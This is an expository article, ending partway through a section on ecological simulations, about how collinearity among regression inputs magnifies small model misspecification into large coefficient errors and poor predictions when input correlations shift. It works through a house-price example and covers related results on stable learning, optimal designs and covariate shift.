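# Collinearity among input variables as a cause of unstable predictions under distribution shift

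## Correlated inputs, imperfect models and changing data

Collinearity means that some weighted combination of a prediction model's input variables hardly varies in the data. Textbooks treat it mainly as a problem for interpreting the model's coefficients. It can also make predictions inaccurate when the model's form is slightly wrong and the data it is applied to differ from the data it was fitted to, both of which are common in practice.

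### A linear model of house prices

Take the task of predicting the sale price of a house from its floor area and its number of rooms. A linear model predicts

price = β₀ + β₁ × area + β₂ × rooms.

The coefficients are β₁ and β₂, where β₁ is the change in the predicted price for one more unit of floor area when the number of rooms stays the same. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients that minimise the average squared difference between predicted and actual prices, counting every house in the sample equally.

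How well OLS can estimate the two coefficients separately depends on how the inputs vary together, which the covariance matrix records. For two inputs, this matrix is a two-by-two table with the variance of each input on the diagonal and their covariance in the other two cells. If the analyst rescales both inputs to mean zero and variance one, the diagonal cells equal 1 and the other two equal the correlation r. Suppose r is 0.9, an invented but plausible figure, since bigger houses tend to have more rooms.

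Each eigenvector of the covariance matrix is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the data along that direction. For area and rooms, one direction runs from small houses with few rooms to large houses with many, with variance 1 + r = 1.9. The other runs from houses with many small rooms to houses with a few large ones, with variance 1 − r = 0.1. The smallest eigenvalue, written γ², is close to zero under strong collinearity.

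Only houses with unusually large or small rooms show whether buyers pay for area or for rooms. At r = 0.9, the sample contains little of this variation in room size. At r = 1 it contains none, so infinitely many pairs of coefficients fit the data equally well and OLS has no unique solution.

Floor area and number of rooms both reflect the size of a house. *Collinearity*, a review and simulation study for ecologists by Dormann, Elith and colleagues, calls this kind of collinearity intrinsic, meaning that several inputs reflect one underlying quantity. It contrasts this with incidental collinearity, which arises by chance, for instance in a small sample, and which a better sampling plan can avoid. Adding more houses of the same kind to the sample would not remove intrinsic collinearity.

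### Measuring collinearity

The pairwise correlation r is the simplest measure of collinearity, and it is enough when there are only two inputs. With more inputs, an analyst needs a measure that accounts for all of them at once.

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much an input's correlation with the other inputs increases the sampling variance of its coefficient. The analyst regresses that input on all the others and computes 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variance that they explain. With two inputs, R² is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 gives 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. The sampling variance of each coefficient is then about 5.3 times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs, and its standard error is about 2.3 times as large.

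The condition number describes the whole set of inputs. It is the square root of the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which for the two house variables is √(1.9/0.1), or about 4.4. (Terminology varies here: Dormann and colleagues note that some authors use the name "condition index" for a similar ratio.) For two standardised inputs every one of these measures follows from r:

| Correlation r | Smallest eigenvalue γ² | VIF | Condition number |
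|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50 | 14 |

Analysts disagree about how much collinearity is too much. According to *Addressing Multicollinearity*, a University of Virginia Library guide for data analysts, the usual threshold for concern is a VIF of 10, though some authors recommend 3 or even 2. In simulations, Dormann and colleagues found that the rule of thumb |r| > 0.7 was a fair indicator of when collinearity starts to severely distort estimates and predictions. For two inputs, a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a VIF of only about 2, while a VIF of 10 requires a correlation of about 0.95. VIF rises smoothly with correlation, with no jump at either threshold.

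Pairwise correlations can also fail to reveal collinearity. The Virginia guide gives an example in which body fat is predicted from triceps skinfold, thigh circumference and midarm circumference in 20 women. Midarm circumference has a correlation of only 0.46 with the skinfold and 0.08 with the thigh, but the two together predict it almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99, and its VIF is about 105. The VIFs of the skinfold and the thigh are 709 and 564. Without the midarm measurement, both fall to 6.8, so the correlation of 0.92 between skinfold and thigh accounts for very little of the original VIFs. The standard deviations along the three eigenvector directions are 1.44, 0.97 and 0.027, which makes the condition number about 53.

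These diagnostics came largely from econometrics. Farrar and Glauber's *Multicollinearity in regression analysis; the problem revisited* appeared as a working paper at MIT's Sloan School of Management in 1964 and as an article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 1967. In 1974, Belsley and Klema's *Detecting and Assessing the Problems Caused by Multicollinearity* listed Farrar and Glauber's method among the existing tests and proposed a replacement from numerical analysis. It defined the condition number of a data matrix as its largest singular value divided by its smallest nonzero one. For centred data with no exact dependence, this agrees with the eigenvalue definition, because the squared singular values are proportional to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Belsley and Klema argued for the condition number because it limits how far a small inaccuracy in the data can move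 the solution. David Belsley, Edwin Kuh and Roy Welsch later included it in their 1980 book *Regression Diagnostics*, which became a standard reference.

### Misspecification and noise

The VIF concerns sampling variance, the uncertainty that comes from having a finite number of noisy observations. A linear model can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to sample size.

The relation between a home's floor area and its price is probably curved, since ten extra square metres may add more to the price of a small flat than to that of a large villa. Area and number of rooms may also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. An extra room may add a good deal to the price of a spacious house but nothing to that of a small one, where it makes the other rooms cramped. A model with one fixed coefficient for area and one for rooms leaves out both effects.

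Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, write the true relation as

y = β̄₀ + β̄₁x₁ + … + β̄ₚxₚ + b(x) + ε.

Here y is the outcome, x₁ to xₚ are the inputs, and the coefficients β̄ describe the linear part of the relation, which Shen and colleagues assume is the same everywhere. ε is random noise with mean zero, such as the effect of a seller in a hurry or of two bidders who want the same house. b(x) is the misspecification error, the part of the true relation that the chosen model leaves out, and δ is its largest absolute value.

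A larger sample averages out ε but not b(x). Two houses with the same area and number of rooms have different values of ε, so the sampling variance of the coefficients shrinks towards zero as more houses are added. But all such houses have the same value of b(x), so adding more of them does not remove it. OLS absorbs into the coefficients whatever part of b(x) is correlated with the inputs. The resulting gap between the fitted coefficients and β̄ is the coefficient error, and collinearity can make it far larger than δ.

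Dormann and colleagues point out that collinearity causes no problem if the analyst knows the correct form of the relation. Noise still makes the estimates less precise, but more data can fix that. Analysts rarely know the correct form when they study house prices or most other things outside a laboratory.

### Environments and shifts

An environment is one joint distribution of inputs and outcome, such as that of one region, period or population. Shen and colleagues construct environments from the sale prices of houses in King County, Washington. The sales all took place within about a year, but the houses were built between 1900 and 2015, so they split the houses by construction date into six periods of about two decades each. They reason that architectural fashion changes over time, which changes both the inputs and the correlations among them. For example, an open-plan house has fewer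 rooms for its area than a Victorian one.

Correlations among inputs change in real data. Dormann and colleagues show that correlations between climate variables differ from one ecological zone to another, and that over decades some change by 0.2 or even reverse sign. They add that stronger correlations tend to be steadier because a fixed causal link often lies behind them. The correlation between temperature and vapour pressure deficit (roughly, the drying power of the air) was around 0.8 at the four stations they examined and fluctuated by only 0.1.

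Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stays the same. For example, builders might switch to open-plan houses while buyers keep paying the same price for any given combination of area and rooms. If buyers also developed a taste for open-plan living, the relation between inputs and price would change and the term would no longer apply. Shen and colleagues make a somewhat weaker assumption than covariate shift, requiring the linear part of the relation to hold in every environment but allowing b(x) to change.

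The expected outcome depends on stable input variables, S, in the same way in every environment. Unstable variables, V, add nothing to the prediction once S is known, but their correlation with S and with the outcome varies between environments. Suppose a third column in the housing data gives the number of power sockets, which buyers do not care about. If a town's building code prescribes a fixed number of sockets per room, the socket count will be correlated with the number of rooms and therefore with price, but this may not be true in a town with a different code. Area and rooms belong to S, and the socket count belongs to V. Its correlation with price is spurious, meaning that it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere.

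### The textbook view of prediction

The usual advice on collinearity is that it harms the interpretation of coefficients much more than it harms prediction. Penn State's online regression lesson *Multicollinearity & Other Regression Pitfalls* demonstrates this with data on 20 people with high blood pressure. Weight and body surface area, two of the inputs, have a correlation of 0.875 and a VIF of 4.28. In a model with surface area alone, each additional square metre is associated with a blood pressure 34.4 mm Hg higher. Adding weight to the model reduces that figure to 5.83, with a standard error of 6.06. Some of that drop is legitimate, since the first coefficient also included the effect of weight. But a standard error larger than the estimate means that the data provide very little information about surface area on its own.

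The predictions barely change. For a person weighing 92 kg with a surface area of two square metres, the prediction is 112.7 mm Hg from the model with weight alone, 114.1 from the model with surface area alone, and 112.8 from the model with both. Penn State explains the contrast by picturing a linear model in two inputs as a flat plane over the floor of input values. Uncorrelated inputs support the plane near all four corners. Strongly correlated inputs lie close to one diagonal, so the plane rests on them like a seat on two legs. It can tilt sideways from one sample to the next, but its height above the diagonal hardly changes.

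Penn State therefore limits its reassurance to predictions "within the scope of the model". That scope has to be the region where the observed combinations of inputs lie, which is narrower than each input's own range would suggest. The lightest weight and the largest surface area both occur in the sample, but a person with both would be far from the diagonal, where there are no data to support the plane. According to the University of Virginia Library, an analyst who only wants predictions can mostly ignore collinearity, particularly if new data will have the same range and pattern of collinearity as the old. Dormann and colleagues say the same of prediction within the sampled range and credit the point to a 2001 textbook by Frank Harrell.

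They also describe what can happen when the condition fails. Suppose only rainfall limits plant growth in a region where rainfall and temperature are strongly correlated. A regression may attribute part of rainfall's effect to temperature, and nobody will notice the error as long as the two move together. But in a climate scenario with higher temperatures and unchanged rainfall, the model will predict a change in growth that won't occur.

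Shen and colleagues argued that when a linear model has the wrong form, collinearity among its inputs can inflate even a small misspecification error into an arbitrarily large error in the coefficients. The model's predictions then become unstable when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data.

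## How collinearity turns a small modelling error into a large coefficient error

Shen and colleagues prove this claim in the first proposition of their paper. They assume unlimited training data, so random noise doesn't affect the fit, and they let b(x) take any shape as long as its absolute value never exceeds δ. The proposition limits how far the fitted coefficients can be from the stable ones, β̄. For the slopes (all the coefficients except the intercept), the error vector has length at most δ/γ, where γ is the standard deviation of the inputs along the direction in which they vary least. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the individual slopes.

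### Regressing the modelling error on the inputs

With unlimited data, OLS minimises the expected squared difference between y and the linear prediction. Let Δ₀ be the error in the fitted intercept and Δ the vector of errors in the fitted slopes. The prediction differs from the stable linear part by Δ₀ + xᵀΔ, where xᵀΔ is short for Δ₁x₁ + … + Δₚxₚ. The outcome differs from the stable linear part by b(x) + ε. Since ε averages zero at every x, it adds the same amount to the expected squared error whatever the coefficients are. OLS therefore picks the Δ₀ and Δ that minimise

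E[(Δ₀ + xᵀΔ − b(x))²],

where E is the average over the population. An analyst who could observe b(x) and regressed it on the inputs would minimise the same expression. The coefficient error is thus the best linear approximation to the part of the relation that the model leaves out.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero. This gives

ΣΔ = c, and so Δ = Σ⁻¹c,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and c lists the covariance of each input with b(x). With a single input, the formula reduces to a covariance divided by a variance, which is the usual slope of a regression line. With several inputs, the inverse matrix does the dividing.

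### Why the inverse divides by the smallest variance

Positions along different eigenvectors of Σ are uncorrelated, so OLS in effect runs a separate one-input regression along each. The slope error along an eigenvector is the covariance of b(x) with the position along it, divided by the variance along it. Inverting Σ replaces each eigenvalue λ with 1/λ, so the direction with the least variance has the largest multiplier, 1/γ².

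The coefficient error grows no faster than 1/γ, rather than 1/γ², because the covariance in the numerator also shrinks with γ. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The inputs have standard deviation γ along the thinnest direction, and b(x) has standard deviation at most δ, so their covariance is at most δγ. Dividing by γ² gives an error of at most δ/γ.

A similar argument bounds the length of the whole vector Δ. The fitted approximation xᵀΔ cannot have a larger variance than b(x), so its variance is at most δ². The inputs have a variance of at least γ² in every direction, so the variance of xᵀΔ is also at least γ² times the squared length of Δ. The length of Δ is therefore at most δ/γ.

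The bound on the intercept error requires one more assumption, that no input vector is longer than 1. The intercept error is the mean of b(x) minus the slope error applied to the mean input, so under this assumption it is at most δ + δ/γ. Adding the slope error, which is at most δ/γ, gives the proposition's bound of 2δ/γ + δ. The bound on the slope error holds without the assumption about length.

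Shen and colleagues conclude that the worst-case error goes to infinity as γ goes to zero. Their proof gives only an upper limit, but a simple case reaches it. Suppose the position along the thinnest direction is +γ or −γ, equally often, and b(x) is +δ at the first position and −δ at the second. A line with slope δ/γ fits these values perfectly, so it is the OLS solution. The line gets steeper as the two positions get closer together, because it still has to rise from −δ to +δ.

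*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also studies changing input distributions and uses the same uniform limit on the modelling error. This limit guarantees that some model in the chosen class predicts well on both the training and the test distribution. OLS may still fail to find that model, and the paper calls the resulting growth in error "misspecification amplification".

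### A worked example with two inputs

Let x₁ be the floor area of a house and x₂ its number of rooms, rescaled to standard normal variables (bell-shaped, with mean zero and variance one). Their correlation is 0.99, rather than the 0.9 used earlier. The thin direction is (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which is positive for houses with few rooms for their floor area. Its variance is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so γ = 0.1.

Suppose the linear model leaves out

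b(x) = 0.1 × sign(x₁ − x₂).

Buyers pay 0.1 more if the rooms are larger than usual and 0.1 less if they are smaller, regardless of how much the size differs. If prices are in units of $100,000, this is a difference of $10,000 either way. The modelling error δ is 0.1 for every house.

The covariance of b(x) with the position along the thin direction is 0.1 times the average absolute value of that position. For a normal variable with mean zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The standard deviation here is 0.1, so the average absolute value is 0.080 and the covariance is 0.0080. Dividing the covariance by the variance of 0.01 gives a slope error of 0.80 along the thin direction.

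The slope error is zero along the other eigenvector, which runs from small houses to large ones, because overall size does not help predict whether x₁ exceeds x₂. The intercept error is also zero, since the premiums and discounts cancel. Dividing the 0.80 slope error by √2 expresses it in terms of the two original inputs, as errors of +0.56 on floor area and −0.56 on the number of rooms.

If both stable coefficients were 0.5, OLS would return 1.06 for area and −0.06 for rooms. An analyst might conclude that area is worth twice as much as it is and that extra rooms are worth nothing. The fitted coefficients still add up to 1, so the model prices a house correctly on average when area and rooms rise together.

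The same b(x) does much less harm when the inputs are less correlated:

| Correlation | γ | Upper limit δ/γ | Length of slope error | Error on area | Error on rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 | +0.18 | −0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.56 | −0.56 |

The modelling error is 0.1 in every row, and the slope error is always 80% of the upper limit. The slope error is ten times as large when the inputs have a correlation of 0.99 as when they are uncorrelated.

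### More data remove the noise and leave the bias

Collinearity amplifies noise by the same factor of 1/γ. For OLS on n samples with noise of standard deviation σ, the analysis by Shen and colleagues gives a total coefficient error of the order of

δ/γ + σ/(γ√n).

The δ/γ term is the bias, which does not depend on n. The other term is the sampling error, which does.

With σ = 1 in the house example, the standard error along the thin direction is 10/√n. It equals 1.0 with 100 houses, 0.1 with 10,000 and 0.01 with a million, while the bias stays at 0.80. With more than about 160 houses, the bias is larger than the standard error, even though the noise in a single price is ten times the modelling error.

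A large sample can also make a wrong coefficient look reliable. With 10,000 houses, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the area coefficient would typically run from about 0.92 to 1.20, far from the stable value of 0.5. More houses would narrow the interval around 1.06.

van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis (2026), in *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results*, measured how quickly data remove the noise when the model is correct. They simulated an outcome that depends on six inputs and tracked one coefficient with a true value of 2. Sample sizes ran from 100 to 100,000, VIFs ran from 1 to 50, and each combination had 1,000 datasets. At a VIF of 50, which for two inputs means a correlation of 0.99, the average absolute error was 0.99 with 100 observations and 0.03 with 100,000. The 95% confidence intervals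 contained the true value about 95% of the time at every level of collinearity.

The effect of a given VIF depends on sample size, which is a good argument against fixed VIF thresholds. Van der Lubbe and colleagues found that even a VIF below 2 noticeably reduced precision with about 100 observations, whereas a VIF of 50 made little practical difference with 50,000 or more.

They then repeated the regressions on data where all six inputs were equally correlated, leaving out one input, whose true coefficient was 3. Errors rose, and the confidence intervals contained the true value less often. Even at a VIF of 1.1, the interval never fell entirely within 0.189 of the true coefficient, the margin they had set for a precise estimate.

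van der Lubbe and colleagues describe this as collinearity amplifying bias, but the amplification is of a different kind from Shen's. If r is the common correlation, each of the five remaining coefficients absorbs 3r/(1 + 4r) of the missing input's effect. That is 0.31 at a VIF of 1.1, already more than the margin of 0.189, and it approaches 0.6 as r approaches 1. The missing input is correlated with what the other five have in common, which is the direction in which they vary most. Its effect therefore ends up along the widest direction and levels off, instead of growing like 1/γ.

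Shen and colleagues simulated a modelling error along the thin direction, using ten inputs in five pairs with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair. They added up the absolute errors of the ten coefficients. For OLS, the total was 3.24 with 500 samples, 3.18 with 2,000 and 3.17 with 10,000, so twenty times as much data reduced it by about 2%.

However, the b(x) in these simulations is xᵀv, where v is the unit eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue. This function is linear in the inputs, so OLS fits all of it, which biases the coefficients by v at any correlation. The absolute entries of a ten-entry unit vector add up to at most √10, or 3.16, about where the OLS error settled. The simulations confirm that more data do not remove the bias, but they do not test whether it grows like 1/γ.

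Social scientists had raised the same concern a few years earlier. Winship and Western (2016), in *Multicollinearity and Model Misspecification*, argue that treating collinearity as a problem of large standard errors, which a bigger sample can solve, is only partly correct. OLS assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated with the model's error term (c = 0 in the formula Δ = Σ⁻¹c), and under collinearity a small departure from this assumption can change the estimates greatly. Winship and Western propose a Bayesian estimator that gives the covariance c a prior distribution instead of fixing it at zero, so its confidence intervals reflect uncertainty about the model as well as sampling error. They apply the estimator to the earnings gap between black and white Americans.

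### When the modelling error lines up with the thin direction

The limit δ/γ describes the worst case. A modelling error of the same size but a different shape can cause a far smaller slope error, even at a correlation of 0.99. For normally distributed inputs, if b(x) jumps from −δ to +δ along some direction, the slope error points in that direction, and its length is 0.80 × δ divided by the standard deviation of the inputs along it. The table applies this rule for steps to the house example, with δ = 0.1 throughout. Its last row is a case with no single step.

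| Shape of b(x) | Length of slope error |
|---|---|
| Step in x₁ − x₂ (room size) | 0.80 |
| Step in a direction 10° away from x₁ − x₂ | 0.30 |
| Step in x₁ alone (floor area) | 0.08 |
| Step in x₁ + x₂ (overall size) | 0.06 |
| Same value at x and −x | 0 |

Turning the step by 10° removes more than half of the slope error. A premium for houses above a certain floor area causes no more error than it would with uncorrelated inputs, and all of that error is in the area coefficient. The ratio between the room-size and overall-size rows is about 14, the condition number at this correlation.

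The last row covers many common modelling errors, such as a missed curve that is symmetric about the average house or a missed interaction proportional to x₁x₂. Both take equal values at x and −x. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, such errors have no covariance with either input, so they affect only the intercept.

Real data are rarely this tidy, and a curve in floor area alone can then affect the coefficient in the thin direction. Suppose the number of rooms levels off in the largest houses, and the price also rises more slowly there than a straight line would predict. The small difference between area and rooms is then greatest where the linear model's predictions are too high. OLS can approximate the missing curve with that difference, but the difference varies so little that it needs a large coefficient.

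The smallest eigenvalue tells an analyst how much damage is possible, but the actual damage also depends on b(x), which is unknown.

### How far uncorrelated inputs can help

Removing the collinearity raises γ and so lowers the limit δ/γ. Shen and colleagues describe an ideal case in which γ is close to 1, so the bias is of the order of δ and no longer depends on collinearity. But the proposition assumes input vectors no longer than 1, and under that assumption γ cannot get close to 1 with two or more inputs. Uncorrelated inputs do have γ = 1 if each is standardised to variance one, but with two or more inputs this standardisation violates the assumption.

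If no input vector is longer than 1, the variances of the p inputs add up to at most 1. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix have the same sum, so the smallest is at most 1/p. Therefore γ is at most 1/√p, and the limit δ/γ is at least δ√p. This is 4δ for the 16 inputs in the King County house data and 10δ for 100 inputs.

Standardising the inputs lowers the limit on the slope error to δ, but a vector of p standardised inputs typically has length √p. A slope error of length δ can therefore still change a prediction by δ√p.

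The same factor appears even when an experimenter can choose which input combinations to observe. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, studied how best to spread observations over the possible inputs of a linear model with p coefficients. Let G be the average of xxᵀ over the chosen observations. The sampling variance of the prediction at a point x is then proportional to

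d(x) = xᵀG⁻¹x.

The average of d(x) over the chosen observations is always p, so the largest value of d(x) cannot be less than p. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the design that minimises this largest value makes it exactly p, and that the same design maximises the determinant of G.

For a model with no intercept and two inputs that can each range from −1 to 1, the best design puts a quarter of the observations at each corner of the square. The inputs are then uncorrelated, and d(x) is 2 at every corner. In the house data with correlation 0.99, d(x) is 200 at the corner where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which represents a large house with few rooms.

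Kiefer and Wolfowitz were dealing with noise. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) used Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem to limit the effect of modelling error. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses among many actions and observes the reward of each one it tries. The paper assumes that p features of an action predict its reward linearly, with an error of at most δ.

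Their proof closely follows that of Shen's proposition. The coefficient error changes the prediction at x by the average, over the design's points a, of b(a) × xᵀG⁻¹a. Since |b(a)| is at most δ, the size of this change is at most δ times the average of |xᵀG⁻¹a|. An average absolute value never exceeds the root mean square, which here equals √d(x). The change is therefore at most δ√d(x), or δ√p under the best design. If the input vectors have length at most 1, d(x) is at most 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of G, so for inputs with mean zero the bound is again Shen's δ/γ.

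Lattimore and colleagues use a design that is slightly worse than the best one but needs only about 4p log log p + 16 distinct actions. Without noise, the resulting predictions are off by at most δ + δ√(2p) for every action, including those the learner never tried.

They also show that no method can do much better in general without trying an enormous number of actions. For some sets of features, the number of trials needed to find an action whose reward is within 2δ of the best grows exponentially with p. With 1,000 features, their formula gives more than ten trillion trials. They adapted this argument from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which studied agents that learn by trial and error.

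The factor √p comes from requiring accurate predictions at every point. Lattimore and colleagues note that ordinary supervised learning has an easier target, the average error over the training distribution. The average squared error is of order p/n + δ², with δ² not multiplied by p. Du and colleagues likewise point out that their learning problem becomes tractable if the data distribution is fixed, and suggest that its difficulty comes from a mismatch between distributions.

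## Why the damage appears only when the correlations change

When floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.99, OLS gives floor area a coefficient of 1.06, although the stable value is 0.5. The fitted model still predicts the prices of similar houses more accurately than the stable coefficients do. In a town where the two variables are uncorrelated, the fitted model's errors are twelve times as large.

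### What a coefficient error costs

Apart from noise, the model's prediction at x misses the expected price by Δ₀ + xᵀΔ − b(x). In the house example the inputs have mean zero and the intercept error is zero. Squaring the miss and averaging over houses then gives

mean squared error = ΔᵀΣΔ − 2Δᵀc + E[b(x)²].

Σ and c are the same covariances as in the formula for Δ, but for the houses the analyst wants to price, which may differ from the training houses. The last term is the error that the stable linear part would make alone. The coefficient error adds ΔᵀΣΔ and the cross term −2Δᵀc, whose absolute value is at most 2δ√(ΔᵀΣΔ).

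ΔᵀΣΔ is the sum, over the eigenvectors of Σ, of the squared coefficient error along each eigenvector times the variance of the inputs along it. In the house example, the whole error of 0.80 lies along the thin direction. While the inputs are correlated, the variance in that direction is 0.01, so the error contributes 0.80² × 0.01, or 0.0064. If the inputs become uncorrelated, the variance rises to 1 and the contribution to 0.64.

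In the training data the coefficient error actually helps. OLS makes ΣΔ equal to c there, so the cross term is −2ΔᵀΣΔ and the mean squared error comes to E[b(x)²] − ΔᵀΣΔ. That is 0.0100 − 0.0064 = 0.0036, with a square root of 0.060. But ΣΔ = c holds only for the distribution on which OLS fitted the model. The table keeps the coefficients fixed and changes the correlation in the new data:

| Correlation in new data | Variance along thin direction | ΔᵀΣΔ | Root-mean-square error, OLS | Root-mean-square error, stable linear part |
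|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.060 | 0.10 |
| 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| −0.99 | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.05 | 0.10 |

With prices in units of $100,000, the typical OLS error rises from $6,000 to $72,000 when the correlation disappears. OLS loses its advantage once the correlation falls to 0.96, which most people would still call very strong.

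The errors are worst for kinds of houses that are rare in the training data. For example, if a house's floor area is one standard deviation above average and its number of rooms is one standard deviation below, the effects of the two variables cancel out under the stable coefficients. Its expected price is $10,000 above average, entirely because of the premium for large rooms, but OLS predicts $113,000 above average.

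A shift in the averages can do similar damage. If the average new house lies at μ instead of zero, the squared error gains a term in (μᵀΔ)², which is large when μ lies along the thin direction. A shift to a town where houses are bigger, with rooms in proportion, causes no trouble.

### The worst-case ratio

An analyst who doesn't know the coefficient error Δ can still bound how many times larger the mean squared prediction error it causes could be in the new data than in the training data. The largest possible value of ΔᵀΣ_testΔ divided by ΔᵀΣ_trainΔ, over all Δ, is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_train⁻¹Σ_test. For houses, it is 1/0.01 = 100 when the correlation falls from 0.99 to 0, and 1.99/0.01 = 199 when it falls to −0.99. The error in the example reaches both limits because it lies exactly along the direction in which the training inputs vary least.

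The variance of xᵀΔ in the training data is at most δ², so if the means don't change, its mean square in the new data is at most δ² times this eigenvalue. The root-mean-square error is therefore at most δ(1 + √100), or 1.1, when the correlation falls to 0. The actual error is 0.72, about two thirds of this bound.

The ratio depends on the direction in which the variance changes. If the new town has twice the variance in overall size but the same close relationship between area and rooms, the eigenvalue is only 2. The OLS error doesn't change, since Δ is zero in that direction.

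### Why validation picks the fragile model

Analysts usually choose between models by comparing their errors on held-out data. The held-out houses come from the same distribution as the training houses, so the stable coefficients again give an error that is higher by 0.0064.

Suppose, as before, that the noise in a single price has a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared errors are then 1.0036 for OLS and 1.0100 for the stable coefficients. The gap is small, but with 10,000 held-back houses it is about four standard errors. Adding more houses with the same correlations makes the analyst more confident in OLS, the fragile model. Cross-validation on random subsets also favors OLS, because the subsets share those correlations.

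A sample from a different environment is far more informative. With only 100 houses from a town where the inputs are uncorrelated, the comparison would favour the stable coefficients by nearly three standard errors on average.

### No single correct set of coefficients

The coefficients OLS finds are the best available for the training distribution. They may not be the best for another distribution, because the best straight line through a curve depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

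Suppose that price, in thousands of dollars, equals 4 × area − 0.01 × area², with area in square metres. In a town where areas are spread evenly between 50 and 100 square metres, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 2.5. In a town where they are spread evenly between 100 and 150 square metres, the slope is 1.5. Analysts who each fitted a line correctly would report that an extra square metre is worth $2,500 in the first town and $1,500 in the second.

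*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) states the general result that, among populations with the same true relation, the best linear coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the relation is nonlinear. It cites an earlier treatment by the econometrician Halbert White, *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980). The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), defines a regression as misspecified when its coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) summarizes the practical consequence as "it matters where the regressors fall" (regressors are inputs).

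Buja and colleagues note that two studies with the same input variables, outcome and model can report different coefficients without contradicting each other. Meta-analysts may then see differences between populations that come only from how each study's inputs were distributed.

In the house example, OLS would give area a coefficient of 0.56 in a town with uncorrelated inputs and 1.06 in a town where their correlation is 0.99. Each model has an error of 0.060 in its own town, but their errors differ greatly in other towns. The model from the uncorrelated town has an error of 0.094 at a correlation of 0.99 and 0.069 at −0.99, so it beats the stable linear part everywhere in the table. The model from the correlated town has an error of 0.72 in the uncorrelated town.

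In the analysis by Shen and colleagues, the coefficients β̄ are "stable" in the sense that they leave a modelling error of at most δ at every x. Any other coefficients that meet this standard give predictions within 2δ of the stable ones everywhere. If the inputs range from −R to R along some direction, the slopes along it can therefore differ by at most 2δ/R. With δ = 0.1, that limit is 0.2 for R = 1 and 0.67 for R = 0.3, which is roughly as far as the training houses extend along the thin direction. The requirement narrowly constrains the coefficients only if it also holds for combinations of inputs well outside the training data, an assumption that the training data can't confirm.

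### Least squares under covariate shift in general

The same problem exists beyond linear models. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy consider any finite set of models that includes one within δ of the true relation everywhere. They measure the shift by C, the largest ratio of the test density to the training density at any x. They prove that even with unlimited data, least squares can pick a model whose squared test error is arbitrarily close to Cδ², although the model within δ has a squared test error of at most δ².

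The proof needs only two models. With δ = 0.05 and C = 100, the good model is off by 0.05 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.0025. The bad model is exactly right on 99% of the training data and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the remaining 1%, so its mean squared error is slightly below 0.0025 and least squares selects it. If all the test data fall in that 1%, the bad model's mean squared error rises to almost 0.25. Least squares similarly gains a little accuracy on typical houses and loses a great deal on unusual ones.

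Amortila and his co-authors also give an algorithm that avoids this without any information about the test data. Disagreement-based regression compares two models only on training points where their predictions differ by at least 3δ. At such a point the good model is within δ of the truth, so the other model must be off by at least 2δ. Apart from noise, the good model therefore has the smaller error in every comparison. The algorithm compares each model with all the others and selects the one with the best worst-case result. The squared test error of the selected model is at most 17δ² plus a sampling term. That term still grows with C, but it shrinks as the sample grows.

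This requirement can be demanding. In the house example with δ = 0.1, the predictions from OLS and the stable coefficients have to differ by at least 0.3, which happens for about 17 training houses in 100,000. The guarantee also requires C to be finite. For normal inputs whose correlation drops from 0.99 to 0, C is infinite, although the eigenvalue ratio is only 100. Amortila and colleagues say the algorithm doesn't appear to be computationally tractable, and they leave its practical value to future work.

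Whether the amplification can be avoided depends on which of the two ratios is bounded. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to make decisions from the recorded results of earlier ones, Amortila and colleagues show that a bounded density ratio is enough to avoid it. They contrast this with earlier lower bounds that assume only a bounded eigenvalue ratio, which measures the data's coverage for linear models. Under that weaker condition, methods that use a reasonable amount of data cannot avoid an error of the order of δ times the square root of the eigenvalue ratio.

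### Evidence from ecology

Ecologists have studied changed correlations because they often fit a model in one region or climate and apply it to another. Dormann and colleagues ran the largest simulation. Each dataset had 1,000 cases and 21 inputs: four groups of five correlated inputs and one independent input. They used eight levels of collinearity and five true relations between the inputs and the outcome, from a single linear effect to a mixture of curves and an interaction. They generated 100 datasets for each combination, 4,000 in total, and analysed them with 23 methods.

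They then tested every fitted model on data with five kinds of correlation structure. One kept the training structure, one had somewhat stronger collinearity, and one had somewhat weaker collinearity. In the fourth, inputs became less correlated only at high values, and in the fifth, all 21 inputs were independent.

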